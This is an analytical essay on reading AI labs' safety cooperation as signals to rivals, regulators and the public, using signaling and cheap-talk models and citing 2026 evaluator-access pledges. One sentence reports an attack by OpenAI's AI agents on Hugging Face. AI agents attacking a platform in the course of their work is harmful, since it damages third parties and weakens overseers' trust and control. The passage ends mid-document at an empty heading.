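# Who is an AI lab's cooperation meant for? Telling signals to regulators and the public from signals to rivals

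## What is a signal between AI labs, and what is enmity?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. People in the field call them labs. They compete for customers, researchers and investment, and each wants to make the next large advance first. But they sometimes sign joint statements, adopt one another's safety promises, or test one another's models. Officials, journalists and researchers then have to decide what this cooperation shows about how the labs regard each other.

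In a typical case from September 2026, Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same, according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described the labs' agreement at the time as a rare moment and asked whether it was a turning point.

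A good many parties saw Altman's pledge, and they could do different things about it:

- Anthropic and the other labs could match it, ignore it or, if they believed it, change the pace of their own work.
- The US government could legislate, investigate or hold off. By early October it was doing the last two at once. Executives of six companies had signed a White House document that signalled no regulation for now and listed voluntary steps, outside auditors among them, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports, while the Federal Trade Commission had a probe of the whole industry open.
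- Customers could hand more of their work to OpenAI's products, or less.
- Employees could stay or leave, and people with several job offers could pick a different one.
- Investors could put in money, and decide at what valuation.
- Safety researchers could take part in the scheme or criticise it in public.

Only the first group consists of rivals.

### Signals, costs and indices

A signal is an observable act or statement from which others infer something that the sender knows and they do not. Altman's pledge is a signal because he knows how much access OpenAI intends to give, while everyone else has to guess. An audience is any party whose response matters to the sender. A signal can have several audiences, as the pledge did with Anthropic and the White House. Outsiders are all audiences other than competing labs, such as a hospital choosing between two AI suppliers.

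Some signals are cheap talk, which means claims that require no sacrifice, bind no one and cannot be checked. An executive's remark that he would be delighted to see a rival succeed is cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice, which makes it less attractive to a sender who lacks the quality being signaled. If a lab gave a competitor some of its scarce computing chips, it would be giving up something that a lab bent on winning would badly want to keep.

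The standard account of how cost makes a signal informative comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, an employer can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant is. Group I workers produce 1 and Group II workers produce 2, regardless of education. Getting *y* units of education costs a Group I worker *y* but a Group II worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some threshold level of education and 1 to everyone else.

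If the threshold is 1.5, a Group I worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he gets without studying, so he doesn't study. A Group II worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1, so he studies. The employer's belief that educated applicants are the productive ones is therefore correct, and nobody has a reason to act differently. The same holds for any threshold between 1 and 2. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different kinds of sender act differently, so their actions reveal which kind they are. *Education as advertisement* (Ishida, 2004) applies the term to models of this sort.

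The same market can settle into a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which all kinds of sender act alike and the observer learns nothing from the act. Spence found two versions, one in which nobody studies and one in which everybody does because the employer assumes that applicants without a diploma are unproductive. Suppose half the workers belong to each group and the employer requires 0.4 units of education. If everyone meets the requirement, he pays the average, 1.5. A Group I worker then nets 1.1 and a Group II worker 1.3, both more than the wage of 1 he offers to anyone without the education. Spence noted that this version can arise even if education costs both groups the same, so a job requirement can persist indefinitely without conveying any information. Something close to pooling happened in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking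 the US government to help build tools for pacing AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory from Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, yet his signature looks the same as an enthusiast's.

Spence also mentioned, in a footnote, that education may bring returns other than the wage, such as status. This matters a great deal for the labs. Suppose 1.5 units of education bring anyone who has them an extra 1.1 in status. A Group I worker who studies now ends up with 2 − 1.5 + 1.1 = 1.6, so he studies too. Once everyone is educated, the employer cuts the wage to the average of 1.5. Studying still leaves the Group I worker with 1.1, more than the 1 he would get without it. The diploma costs as much as before but no longer separates the two groups.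 To separate them again, the employer would have to require more than 2.1 units.

So even a large sacrifice is informative only if, after subtracting whatever the sender gains, it is greater for one kind of sender than for another. Writers on AI policy often use a looser definition of a costly signal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts any statement or action as costly if the sender will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for failing to make good on it. A public promise qualifies because it commits whoever makes it, and so does money that a company sinks into testing facilities at the start. This definition helps in judging whether a lab will keep its word, but leaves open whether a friendly lab and a hostile one would find it equally easy to make the same promise.

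In 1970, the political scientist Robert Jervis, writing about states, distinguished signals from indices. Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, describes his signals as those an actor can send "on the cheap", and his indices as evidence of future behaviour that is too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. Snyder equates the pair with what are now called cheap talk and costly signals. Spence borrowed Jervis's words but changed their meaning. He used "signal" for anything the sender can alter, including diplomas, and "index" for a trait the sender cannot alter, such as age. Jervis's sense is more useful for reading a lab, because a company can alter nearly everything it does and we want to know how hard its actions would be to fake.

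Altman's pledge in September was easy to make, but the terms that OpenAI agreed with four outside organisations on 16 November are closer to an index. According to thezvi, one of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models and training data. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen. The terms are some evidence of how much OpenAI will let outsiders see, but very little evidence of how it would react to a victory by Anthropic. Spence made the same point about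 diplomas, arguing that the cost of a signal can be related to one kind of ability and not to another, so the signal is informative for some jobs and useless for others.

### Enmity in a model of the race

Enmity is how much a lab would mind a rival's victory. The term comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper models several teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works safely, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who builds the AI as long as it is safe. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Values above 1 would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success, but the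 paper does not consider them.

In the model, higher enmity leads to more risk. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins, and its AI is then safe with probability *s*. The smaller *μ* is, the more the race depends on cutting corners rather than on skill.

In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. Let all *n* teams sit at the same safety level, and let one of them consider shaving a small amount *ε* off its own. Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to a rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra bit of winning probability is worth the difference, *se*. Against this stands a loss of *ε*/*n*, because the team had a one-in-*n* chance of winning anyway and would now win with a less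 safe system. Teams stop cutting where gain and loss balance, which is at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if *μ* is at least *en*. Enmity enters only on the side of the gain. A team that hardly minds losing has little to buy with its corner-cutting.

With two teams and *μ* = 0.5, the formula gives a 75% chance of disaster at *e* = 1, 50% at *e* = 0.5 and zero at *e* = 0.25. Lower enmity also reduces the risk in the paper's other versions, where teams know their own capability or everybody's.

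These figures are illustrations from a very simple model, which has one finish line and gives every team the same enmity towards every other, whereas a real lab may feel more enmity towards one competitor than another. Still, people outside the labs have good reason to estimate *e*. An official choosing between voluntary steps and binding rules would choose differently for labs near 0.25 than for labs near 1. Labs with low enmity have little to gain from breaking a safety agreement, so a light arrangement might hold, but when enmity is high the agreement needs inspectors and penalties. Because *e* describes how a lab would value something that has not happened yet, outsiders cannot look it up and have to infer it from what the lab does and says.

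In 2018 OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level AI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, cites this commitment as a step that a company can take against a race to the bottom. Taken at face value, it describes a lab with *e* near zero towards such a project, but it leaves OpenAI room to deny that any actual rival qualifies.

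### Distrust, competition and dislike

Three other things look like enmity from outside. The first, distrust, is doubt about what the rival will do, and it is the hardest of the three to tell from enmity. The formula above contains no distrust, since in equilibrium each team correctly foresees how careful the others will be, yet the teams still race. Labs can also race out of distrust without any enmity. An example requires going a step beyond the simplest version of the model and letting labs differ in how careful they are. One lab has a safety level of 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5, and its rival is just as careful. Winning is worth 0.9 to it and losing 0.45. A second lab has no enmity but believes that its rival's safety level is only 0.45. Winning is again worth 0.9 and losing 0.45. The two labs have the same reason to hurry, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching them hurry.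 Credible inspection of the rival might remove the second lab's reason completely, but it would not remove the first lab's, because that lab already believes its rival is safe.

Askell and colleagues distinguish trust from enmity. They treat trust as a company's estimate of how likely the other is to cooperate, and enmity as part of the payoffs, where it affects how bad losing the race would be. They add that each can affect the other. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish them less strictly and list "building trust" among the ways to lower enmity, which may be one source of the confusion. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and this could be true even of labs with no enmity between them. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes him and gives the usual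 reason, that a company slowing down alone risks letting its competitors move ahead.

Commercial competition is the contest for customers, talent and money. It can increase enmity, because lost profit is one reason a company may mind a rival's win, but either can change without the other. In the model, when *μ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% without any change in enmity. Companies can also cooperate on one thing while they fight over another, and Askell and colleagues warn against confusing cooperation on safety with an end to competition. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, as Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports.

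*e* describes what an outcome is worth to whoever decides for the lab. It doesn't measure personal dislike, though the word "enmity" and the paper's remark about teams that "hate each other" suggest that it does. Enmity may be low between two chief executives who detest each other, if both think that a safe success by the other's company would be nearly as good as their own. It may also be high between friends whose companies stand to lose everything if they are not first.

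According to Boise State Public Radio, Altman made his pledge after details of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had shaken the field and the dangers of the technology had caught the public's attention. Anthropic had already promised to admit evaluators, so a refusal by OpenAI would have been conspicuous. A lab in that position had good reason to make the pledge whether its *e* was close to 1 or close to 0, because outsiders would reward it either way. The pledge is therefore not a reliable sign of warmer relations between the labs.

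## Why is cooperation that outsiders reward weak evidence of reduced enmity?

An outside reward is anything a lab gains from outsiders who see it cooperate, regardless of how its rivals respond, such as gentler treatment by regulators or easier hiring. Altman's pledge would have earned a lab this kind of reward whether it was friendly or hostile to its rivals. How strongly such an act still indicates reduced enmity depends on the size of the reward.

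### The lab's decision

Suppose a joint safety pledge imposes a burden of 4 units on any lab that signs, counting staff time, disclosure and lost freedom of action. Signing also improves relations with the rival. A low-enmity lab values that improvement at 5 units, because it would be fairly content with a safe win by the rival and benefits from whatever makes both labs more careful. A high-enmity lab values the improvement at 1 unit, because much of what helps the rival hurts the lab.

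If outsiders ignore the pledge, the low-enmity lab gains 5 − 4 = 1 and signs. The high-enmity lab would get 1 − 4 = −3, so it doesn't sign. This is a separating equilibrium, so an observer who sees a signature knows that the lab has low enmity. If outsiders instead reward signatories with 4, the low-enmity lab gets 5 + 4 − 4 = 5 and the high-enmity lab gets 1 + 4 − 4 = 1, so both sign. An observer who thought there was a 30% chance of low enmity before seeing a signature should still think so afterwards.

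The reward works like the status that came with Spence's diploma. Without it, the high-enmity lab would lose 3 by signing the pledge, so a reward above 3 leads both labs to sign. The low-enmity lab still gets 4 more out of the pledge than the other does, but observers see only the signature, not how much the lab gained by signing. A reward of 2 would leave the high-enmity lab at −1, so it wouldn't sign, and a signature would be as informative as with no reward at all. A reward from outsiders therefore weakens the evidence only if it is large enough to get a lab with no goodwill to sign.

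### The observer's inference

Real labs are less predictable than this, since a low-enmity lab may decline a pledge because its lawyers object, and a high-enmity lab may sign because a board member insists. Suppose that, without outside rewards, a low-enmity lab signs with probability 0.8 and a high-enmity lab with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the observer again starts from a 0.30 chance of low enmity. Out of 1,000 labs, 300 have low enmity, and 240 of them sign. Of the 700 with high enmity, 70 sign. Since 240 of the 310 signatories have low enmity, a signature should raise the observer's estimate from 0.30 to about 0.77.

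Then outsiders start to reward signing, and the probability of signing rises to 0.95 for low-enmity labs and 0.85 for high-enmity ones. Now 285 low-enmity labs and 595 high-enmity labs sign, so the estimated probability that a signer has low enmity is 285/880, or about 0.32.

The two cases differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the act is from a less hostile lab than from a more hostile one. To update, the observer multiplies the odds of low enmity, here 3 to 7, by this ratio, which is 8 without the rewards and about 1.1 with them. A friendly lab is more likely to sign when there are rewards, but a hostile lab is then almost as likely to sign, so the signature provides almost no evidence of low enmity. Even if a lab that had softened towards its rival would surely sign, a signature may therefore give no reason to think that the lab has softened.

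The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, work out a more general version for people who do good deeds. In their model somebody contributes partly out of conviction, partly for a material reward and partly for reputation, and an observer who sees the contribution learns only the sum of the three. Let *y* be the size of the reward, and suppose that how much people want it has nothing to do with how strong their convictions are. When the observer estimates somebody's conviction, the weight to put on an unusually large contribution is

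1/(1 + *y*²*σ*ᵧ²/*σ*ₐ²),

where *σ*ᵧ measures how widely people differ in their appetite for the reward and *σ*ₐ how widely they differ in conviction. If the two spreads are equal, the weight is 1 when there is no reward, a half at *y* = 1 and a fifth at *y* = 2.

The weight an observer should give cooperation as evidence of goodwill can even be negative. Suppose the labs with the most enmity also most want the government's favour, because they want so badly to win. Goodwill and desire for the reward are then negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.8 and *y* = 2, Bénabou and Tirole's general formula gives a weight of −1/3, so an observer should take greater cooperation as a sign of *less* goodwill. It is unclear whether the labs are like this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that a cooperative act must count at least a little in a lab's favour.

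In the same model, publicity also makes the inference harder, because people differ in how much they care about their image and those differences matter more when an act is more visible. Frankel and Kartik (2019) reach a similar result in *Muddled Information*. In their model, people differ in what they would do with nobody to impress and in how easily they can do more for show. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about the second trait and less about the first. Their slides for *Improving Information* include in the second trait how much someone stands to gain from a better outcome. A pledge that the White House rewards heavily might therefore mainly show which labs have the most to gain from pleasing the White House. Frankel and Kartik also find that letting more observers see an act can leave the existing observers worse informed. If so, Altman's September pledge may have been harder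 for Anthropic to interpret because the public could see it too.

### Refusals, and cooperation that outsiders punish

Of the 1,000 labs, 120 refuse the well-rewarded pledge, and only 15 of those have low enmity. After a refusal, the observer's estimate of the probability of low enmity is therefore 15/120, or 0.125. Refusing lowers the estimate by 0.175 from the initial 0.30, while signing raises it by only about 0.02. The estimates after signing and refusing, weighted by how often each happens, must average to 0.30. When nearly every lab signs, signing therefore can't move the estimate far, but a rare refusal can move it much more.

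*Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2024) describes the same pattern as a shift from honour to stigma. When few people do a good deed, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, those who do it earn great honour and nobody thinks worse of the rest. As more people take part, the honour shrinks and the stigma of abstaining grows, because only the least public-spirited still abstain. The White House document that executives of six companies signed was closer to the case where many take part. If Washington had asked a seventh lab to sign and it had refused, observers would have learned more from the refusal than from any one of the signatures.

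How much more depends on what other reasons a lab might have for refusing. In the example, refusing the *unrewarded* pledge would have brought the estimate down to about 0.09, below 0.125, so stigma doesn't grow with participation there as it does in *Laws and Norms*. In that paper, everyone below a certain level of public spirit abstains and nobody above it does. In the example, one in twenty friendly labs still turns the reward down, perhaps on legal advice, and that possibility protects the reputation of every lab that refuses. A lab may also think the pledge is bad policy. An observer should check for such reasons before reading a refusal as hostility.

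Outsiders can also punish cooperation. For example, investors may be angry if a lab gives unpublished security research to a competitor. Suppose their anger lowers the probability of cooperating by five percentage points, from 0.8 to 0.75 for friendly labs and from 0.1 to 0.05 for hostile ones. That removes one in sixteen of the friendly cooperators but half of the hostile ones. The likelihood ratio rises from 8 to 15, and the estimated probability that a lab is friendly, given that it cooperated, rises from 0.77 to 0.87.

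| How outsiders respond | Low-enmity lab cooperates | High-enmity lab cooperates | Estimate of low enmity if it cooperates | Estimate if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| They reward it | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.125 |
| They punish it | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

Foster (2020) makes a related argument in *Strategic Symbolic Politics* that politicians can make a message to one group of voters believable by displeasing another. Giving up a reward should work much like accepting a punishment. Bénabou and Tirole (2006) cite studies in which anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1% of donations, and note that people widely consider these gifts the most admirable.

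Cooperation that outsiders would punish is stronger evidence of reduced enmity only if the lab gains nothing else from it. Two companies that secretly fix prices are also cooperating in a way that outsiders would punish, and they do it for the money. Unpopular cooperation has fewer possible motives, but profit may still be one of them.

### Discounting and augmentation

In *The processes of causal attribution*, Kelley (1973) describes two principles of how people explain their own and others' behavior. According to the discounting principle, people give one cause less credit for an effect if another plausible cause is also present, as with the rewarded pledge. According to the augmentation principle, they give a cause more credit if the effect came about despite an obstacle, as with the punished pledge.

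Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, illustrate discounting with a wet lawn. You have bought a sprinkler system, you find the grass wet in the morning, and you conclude that the sprinklers worked. Then you read that it rained overnight and become less sure. If your confidence in the sprinklers falls back to where it was before you saw the grass, Khemlani and Oppenheimer call this explaining away. They use the word discounting only if your confidence falls below that level.

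The distinction matters more for a pledge than for a lawn. In the example, the outside reward lowers the estimate from 0.77 to 0.32, still slightly above its starting value. It is also a mistake to conclude that a lab must be cynical because it signed a popular pledge, unless there is reason to think hostile labs are more likely than others to sign.

The evidence is mixed on how well people discount one cause of behavior when another could explain it. Khemlani and Oppenheimer cite researchers who think people discount too little, others who think they discount too much, and one who thinks they get it about right. Some of the apparent discounting came from the questionnaires. Many studies used a single scale with the person at one end and the situation at the other, so giving more weight to the situation automatically meant giving less to the person. According to a review by McClure that they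 discuss, many of the effects disappear when researchers ask about each cause separately.

*Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (Fischhoff and Shaklee, 1977) reports three experiments in which people made errors in both directions. Learning that a second possible cause was present did not change subjects' belief that the first had played a part, but learning that the second had definitely played a part weakened that belief. Fischhoff and Shaklee called this the principle of minimal causation, in which people look for one sufficient cause and then stop. Readers of lab news who reason this way would ignore the fact that a pledge also pleases regulators, but would decide that goodwill played no part once a leaked memo showed that the lab had regulators in mind.

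Rehder and Waldmann, in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, describe a worse error, which they call a rich-get-richer principle. Their subjects often took the presence of one cause to make another more likely rather than less. If observers reasoned this way about a pledge, news of a large outside reward would make them more confident that the labs had become less hostile to each other.

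*Confusing Context with Character* (Han, Liu and Loewenstein, 2022) reports the experiment that comes closest to the labs' situation. People online were randomly assigned one partner for a game that encouraged cooperation and another for a game with less friendly incentives. They could then choose whose gift to receive in a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give another. Because the assignment was random, the partner from the cooperative game was no more generous on average. Yet subjects were willing to pay to get that partner's gift, because they credited the partner with cooperation that the incentives had produced. The subjects were ordinary people playing for small sums. Officials who read company statements for a living may do better, but that isn't a safe assumption.

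People seem better at anticipating that *others* will discount their good deeds. Bénabou and Tirole report an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people whether they would become blood donors. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, only 30% did, and when women could give the money to a cancer charity, 53% did. Men's answers changed much less. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women care more about seeing themselves, and being seen, as caring people, and that payment spoils this impression. Their model predicts the pattern if women do care more about this, but the experiment did not test that assumption.

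### Mixed motives

An outside reward doesn't show that a company lacks goodwill, because companies nearly always act from several motives at once. Among the 880 labs that sign the rewarded pledge, 285 have low enmity, and most of those would have signed without the reward. The reward doesn't change their goodwill, but it makes them hard to distinguish from the 595 other labs that sign the same text.

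An observer in this position should rely on other evidence about the lab. If they had good grounds to put the chance of low enmity at 0.8 before the pledge, they should put it at about 0.82 afterwards. The pledge is weak evidence that the lab has changed, but it gives no reason to abandon an opinion based on better evidence.

How far to discount also depends on the case. Khemlani and Oppenheimer summarise an analysis by Morris and Larrick, who identified four things that determine the right amount:

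- How probable the original cause was to begin with. For a pledge, this is the observer's prior estimate of low enmity.
- Whether a cause is sufficient to produce the effect. In the decision example, an outside reward of 4 was enough to bring in a hostile lab and a reward of 2 was not.
- Whether the causes are independent. If officials offered the reward only to labs that they already knew to be on good terms with their competitors, then the offer would itself be a sign of goodwill, and observers should discount less.
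- How many other causes there are. A pledge that pleases the government, customers and recruits has several explanations that require no goodwill towards a rival.

So mixed motives don't justify inferring friendliness from rewarded cooperation, but they do mean that a reward doesn't always make cooperation meaningless. A lab that does much more than the reward can explain still gives observers some evidence of friendliness.

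### Changing relations without revealing them

A stronger objection is that a pledge may change how the labs regard each other later, even if it reveals nothing about how they regard each other now. Engineers who test a rival's model get to know the people who built it. They may also learn that the rival is more careful than they thought, which would reduce distrust even if enmity did not change.

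Bénabou and Tirole suggest one way cooperation might change attitudes. People remember what they did more easily than why they did it, so they partly judge what kind of person they are by their past behaviour. A researcher who has spent months on joint tests may come to think of herself as someone who works with competitors. But if she remembers that her company ran the tests to impress Washington, she has less reason to draw that conclusion, so the reward weakens the effect on her as well as on outside observers. The model is also about individuals, and it is a stretch to speak of a company's self-image in the same sense, because its staff and leaders change.

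Outside rewards can therefore make an act useless as evidence of low enmity but more effective at reducing enmity. Suppose that taking part in a pledge turns one in ten high-enmity signatories into low-enmity ones. Without outside rewards, only 70 high-enmity labs out of the original 1,000 labs sign, and 7 of them change. With rewards, 595 sign and about 60 change, which raises the low-enmity share of signatories from 0.32 to 0.39. This assumes that labs that sign for the reward are as likely to change as the others, and the researcher's case gives some reason to doubt that.

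An official who takes a popular pledge as proof of low enmity might do without inspectors that she needs. If she instead recognizes that the pledge proves nothing, she might stop encouraging such pledges and lose whatever good they do. To learn whether a pledge has worked, she would have to watch how the lab later treats its rival when there is no reward for treating it well. The signature won't help her, because it looks the same whether or not anything changed afterwards.

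## How does a second audience change what a signal can credibly say?

Outsiders can reward a lab for signing a pledge, and their presence can also change whether a rival should believe what the lab says. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989), an economic model of why people make some claims in public and others in private, describes two such effects. A second audience's presence can make a message credible, which the paper calls discipline, or destroy its credibility, which the paper calls subversion.

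The speaker in this model uses only cheap talk, so only the listeners' reactions can keep the speaker honest.

### When talk is credible

Suppose a lab is either willing or unwilling to hold back its next AI model, and only the lab knows which. A rival and a government both want to find out. If the rival were sure that the lab was willing, it would do one thing, such as slowing down too. If it were sure that the lab was unwilling, it would do something else. The same goes for the government, and neither of them cares directly what the other does. Four numbers then describe the lab's position:

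- *v*₁ is what a willing lab gains if the rival correctly takes it for willing rather than mistaking it for unwilling.
- *v*₂ is what an unwilling lab gains if the rival correctly takes it for unwilling rather than mistaking it for willing.
- *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the same two gains when the listener is the government.

A negative number means that the lab would do better to deceive that listener.

Let the lab talk to the rival alone, and let the rival believe it. A willing lab gets *v*₁ by telling the truth and 0 by lying. An unwilling lab gets *v*₂ by telling the truth and 0 by lying. If either number is negative, labs of that kind lie. Both kinds then say the same thing, and the rival has no reason to listen. Private talk with the rival is therefore credible only when *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both positive, and private talk with the government only when *w*₁ and *w*₂ are. (Zero will also do, since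 the lab then gains nothing by lying.)

A public statement reaches both listeners. A willing lab now gets *v*₁ + *w*₁ from telling the truth and an unwilling lab gets *v*₂ + *w*₂, while either lab still gets 0 from lying. Public talk is credible when both sums are positive.

A signal is "credible" here if there is an equilibrium in which the lab sends it honestly. There is always another equilibrium in which nobody listens and the lab therefore has no reason to say anything informative.

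If all four numbers are positive, so are the sums. A lab that would be honest with each listener in private would therefore be honest in public. The reverse doesn't hold, because a large gain from honesty with one listener can outweigh a small gain from deceiving the other. This leaves five possible cases.

| Case | *v*₁, *v*₂ (rival) | *w*₁, *w*₂ (government) | Sums in public | Credible to rival in private | Credible to government in private | Credible in public |
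|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 3, −2 | 1, −1 | 4, −3 | No | No | No |
| One-sided discipline | 3, −2 | 1, 4 | 4, 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subversion | 2, 1 | 1, −3 | 3, −2 | Yes | No | No |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Full communication | 2, 1 | 1, 4 | 3, 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What the numbers stand for

In the no-communication case, if the rival and the government think the lab is willing to hold back, the rival slows down and the government drops its plans for binding rules. An unwilling lab gains 2 by deceiving the rival and 1 by deceiving the government, so it has a reason to tell both the same lie, and it gains more by lying publicly to both than privately to either one. This is the talk-only version of the rewarded pledge, which both friendly and hostile labs were glad to sign.

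In another version of the example, the rival behaves as before, but the government gives any lab it believes is willing to hold back some public money and a licence that caps the size of its training runs. A willing lab gains 1, because it gets the money and would have stayed under the cap anyway. An unwilling lab that falsely claimed to be willing would gain 2 from the rival's slowdown but lose 4 from the government's response, because the cap would stop it from building the model it wants. It therefore does better by telling the truth, so the rival can believe a public claim of willingness that it would have had to ignore if made in private.

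This works only because the government matters more to an unwilling lab than the rival does. If the cap reduced such a lab's payoff by 1.5 instead of 4, the lab would lie in public, and the government would lose the honest answer it could have had in private. Farrell and Gibbons describe a similar firm, which can talk credibly to investors but would always tell a potential competitor that the market isn't worth entering. The competitor can learn something from the firm's public statements if investors matter more to the firm, but if keeping the competitor out matters more, investors can't believe those statements either.

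In the subversion example, labs have reason to be frank with each other. If the rival hears that the lab will hold back, it joins in shared safety work, which a willing lab values at 2. If it hears that the lab will press on, it moves to a different product. An unwilling lab prefers that outcome by 1, because it avoids a head-on clash and doesn't have to show the rival its plans. But if the government is also listening, it would respond to an admission of unwillingness with strict rules, which would leave the lab worse off by 3. An unwilling lab therefore claims to be willing, and the rival learns nothing. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that the same thing happens in treaty talks, where negotiating in public might leave only "vacuous posturing".

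Mutual discipline requires a government that wants speed. If that government gives scarce electricity and defence contracts to labs that it expects to press on, an unwilling lab would gain 3 from them because it would use them fully. A willing lab could gain 1 from them by pretending to go at full speed, and an unwilling lab could gain 1 by telling its rival that it was about to slow down. In private, then, every lab would promise restraint to its rival and speed to its government, and neither listener should believe it. A lab can't make both promises in public. A willing lab that publicly claimed to be pressing on would win the contracts but lose the rival's slowdown, which is worth more to it. Similarly, a politician can tell liberals and conservatives separately that he is on their side, but has to choose when he addresses them together.

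In full communication, the lab faces the rival from the subversion case and the licensing government from the one-sided discipline case, and it has no reason to lie to either.

### Silence and private channels

A lab may prefer not to speak even when it could do so credibly. Suppose the numbers are the same as for mutual discipline and that, before hearing anything, the rival is inclined to slow down and the government is inclined to award the contracts. By keeping quiet, a lab gets both the slowdown and the contracts, for a total of 3. Telling the truth would get it only 2. These totals are the same for willing and unwilling labs, so both prefer silence.

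Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If the boss wants to keep both, and each would stay in the hope of being promoted, he doesn't reveal who is ahead. Farrell and Gibbons expect someone in this position to refuse to speak in public but still make private statements, which are "necessarily meaningless".

The result changes if both listeners initially believe that the lab is willing. An unwilling lab that keeps quiet then gets 0 and could get 2 by announcing that it will press on. It can point out that a lab gains from convincing them if the announcement is true and loses if it is false. Farrell and Gibbons think listeners would find this argument hard to dismiss, so they expect the honest equilibrium to prevail. In the case of subversion, they expect the speaker to tell one listener the truth privately and leave the other uncertain, which is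 also a reason for secret diplomacy.

An outsider who sees only public statements can therefore misread labs in two ways. Labs that say nothing useful in public may still be frank with each other in private, and a lab that keeps quiet may be benefiting from what the two audiences already assume.

### Partial honesty

With only two states, the lab reveals everything or nothing. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) lets the speaker's information vary continuously. Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. It wants the rival to delay, and the government to regulate, in exact proportion to the danger. The rival prefers a shorter delay, and the government prefers stricter regulation. Each listener's bias is the distance between the response it prefers and the one the lab wants.

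If the rival's bias is −½ and the government's is +½, neither learns anything from a private message, because the lab would exaggerate the danger to the rival and play it down to the government. In public, the two incentives cancel. Goltsman and Pavlov show that a speaker publicly addressing two listeners behaves as if it faced one listener with their average bias. The average here is zero, so the lab can state the exact danger and both will believe it.

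If the rival instead agrees with the lab completely, while the government's bias stays at +½, the lab tells the rival everything in private and the government nothing. In public the average bias is ¼, just large enough to prevent any credible message, so the rival learns nothing either.

If the government's bias is 0.4 instead, the average bias is 0.2 and a little information gets through. The lab can credibly reveal only whether the danger is above or below a dividing line. For an average bias *b* between 0 and ¼, a two-message equilibrium puts the line at ½ + 2*b*, which is 0.9 here. A public warning of extreme danger is then quite precise, because it invites regulation that the lab doesn't want, while a public reassurance could mean any level of danger in the lower nine-tenths of the scale.

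Goltsman and Pavlov find that combining public and private messages often conveys more than using either kind alone. The public statement commits the speaker to one account, and private messages add detail for each listener. But the speaker may have to withhold some information in private. In the example with a bias of 0.4, suppose the rival expects to hear the exact figure in a private call after the announcement. A lab whose model is close to the dividing line could then announce whatever suited it with the government and still give the rival an accurate figure. The rival's presence in the audience would no longer give the lab a reason to be honest in public, so the government would stop believing the announcement. Private contact between labs can therefore weaken a public pledge even if they tell each other the truth.

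Private messages have another use when a speaker doesn't need to convince everyone. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) describes a candidate who needs half the voters plus one. If she is good, she tells every voter so. If she isn't, she tells a random bare majority that she is. Suppose voters initially think there is a 40% chance that she is good. A voter who gets the message should raise this to about 57%, because he was more likely to get it if it was true. She therefore wins whether or not she is good. A lab looking for a few investors among many could use the same method, but a lab that needs every serious competitor to slow down could not, because the method leaves some listeners unconvinced.

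### When one audience supplies the cost

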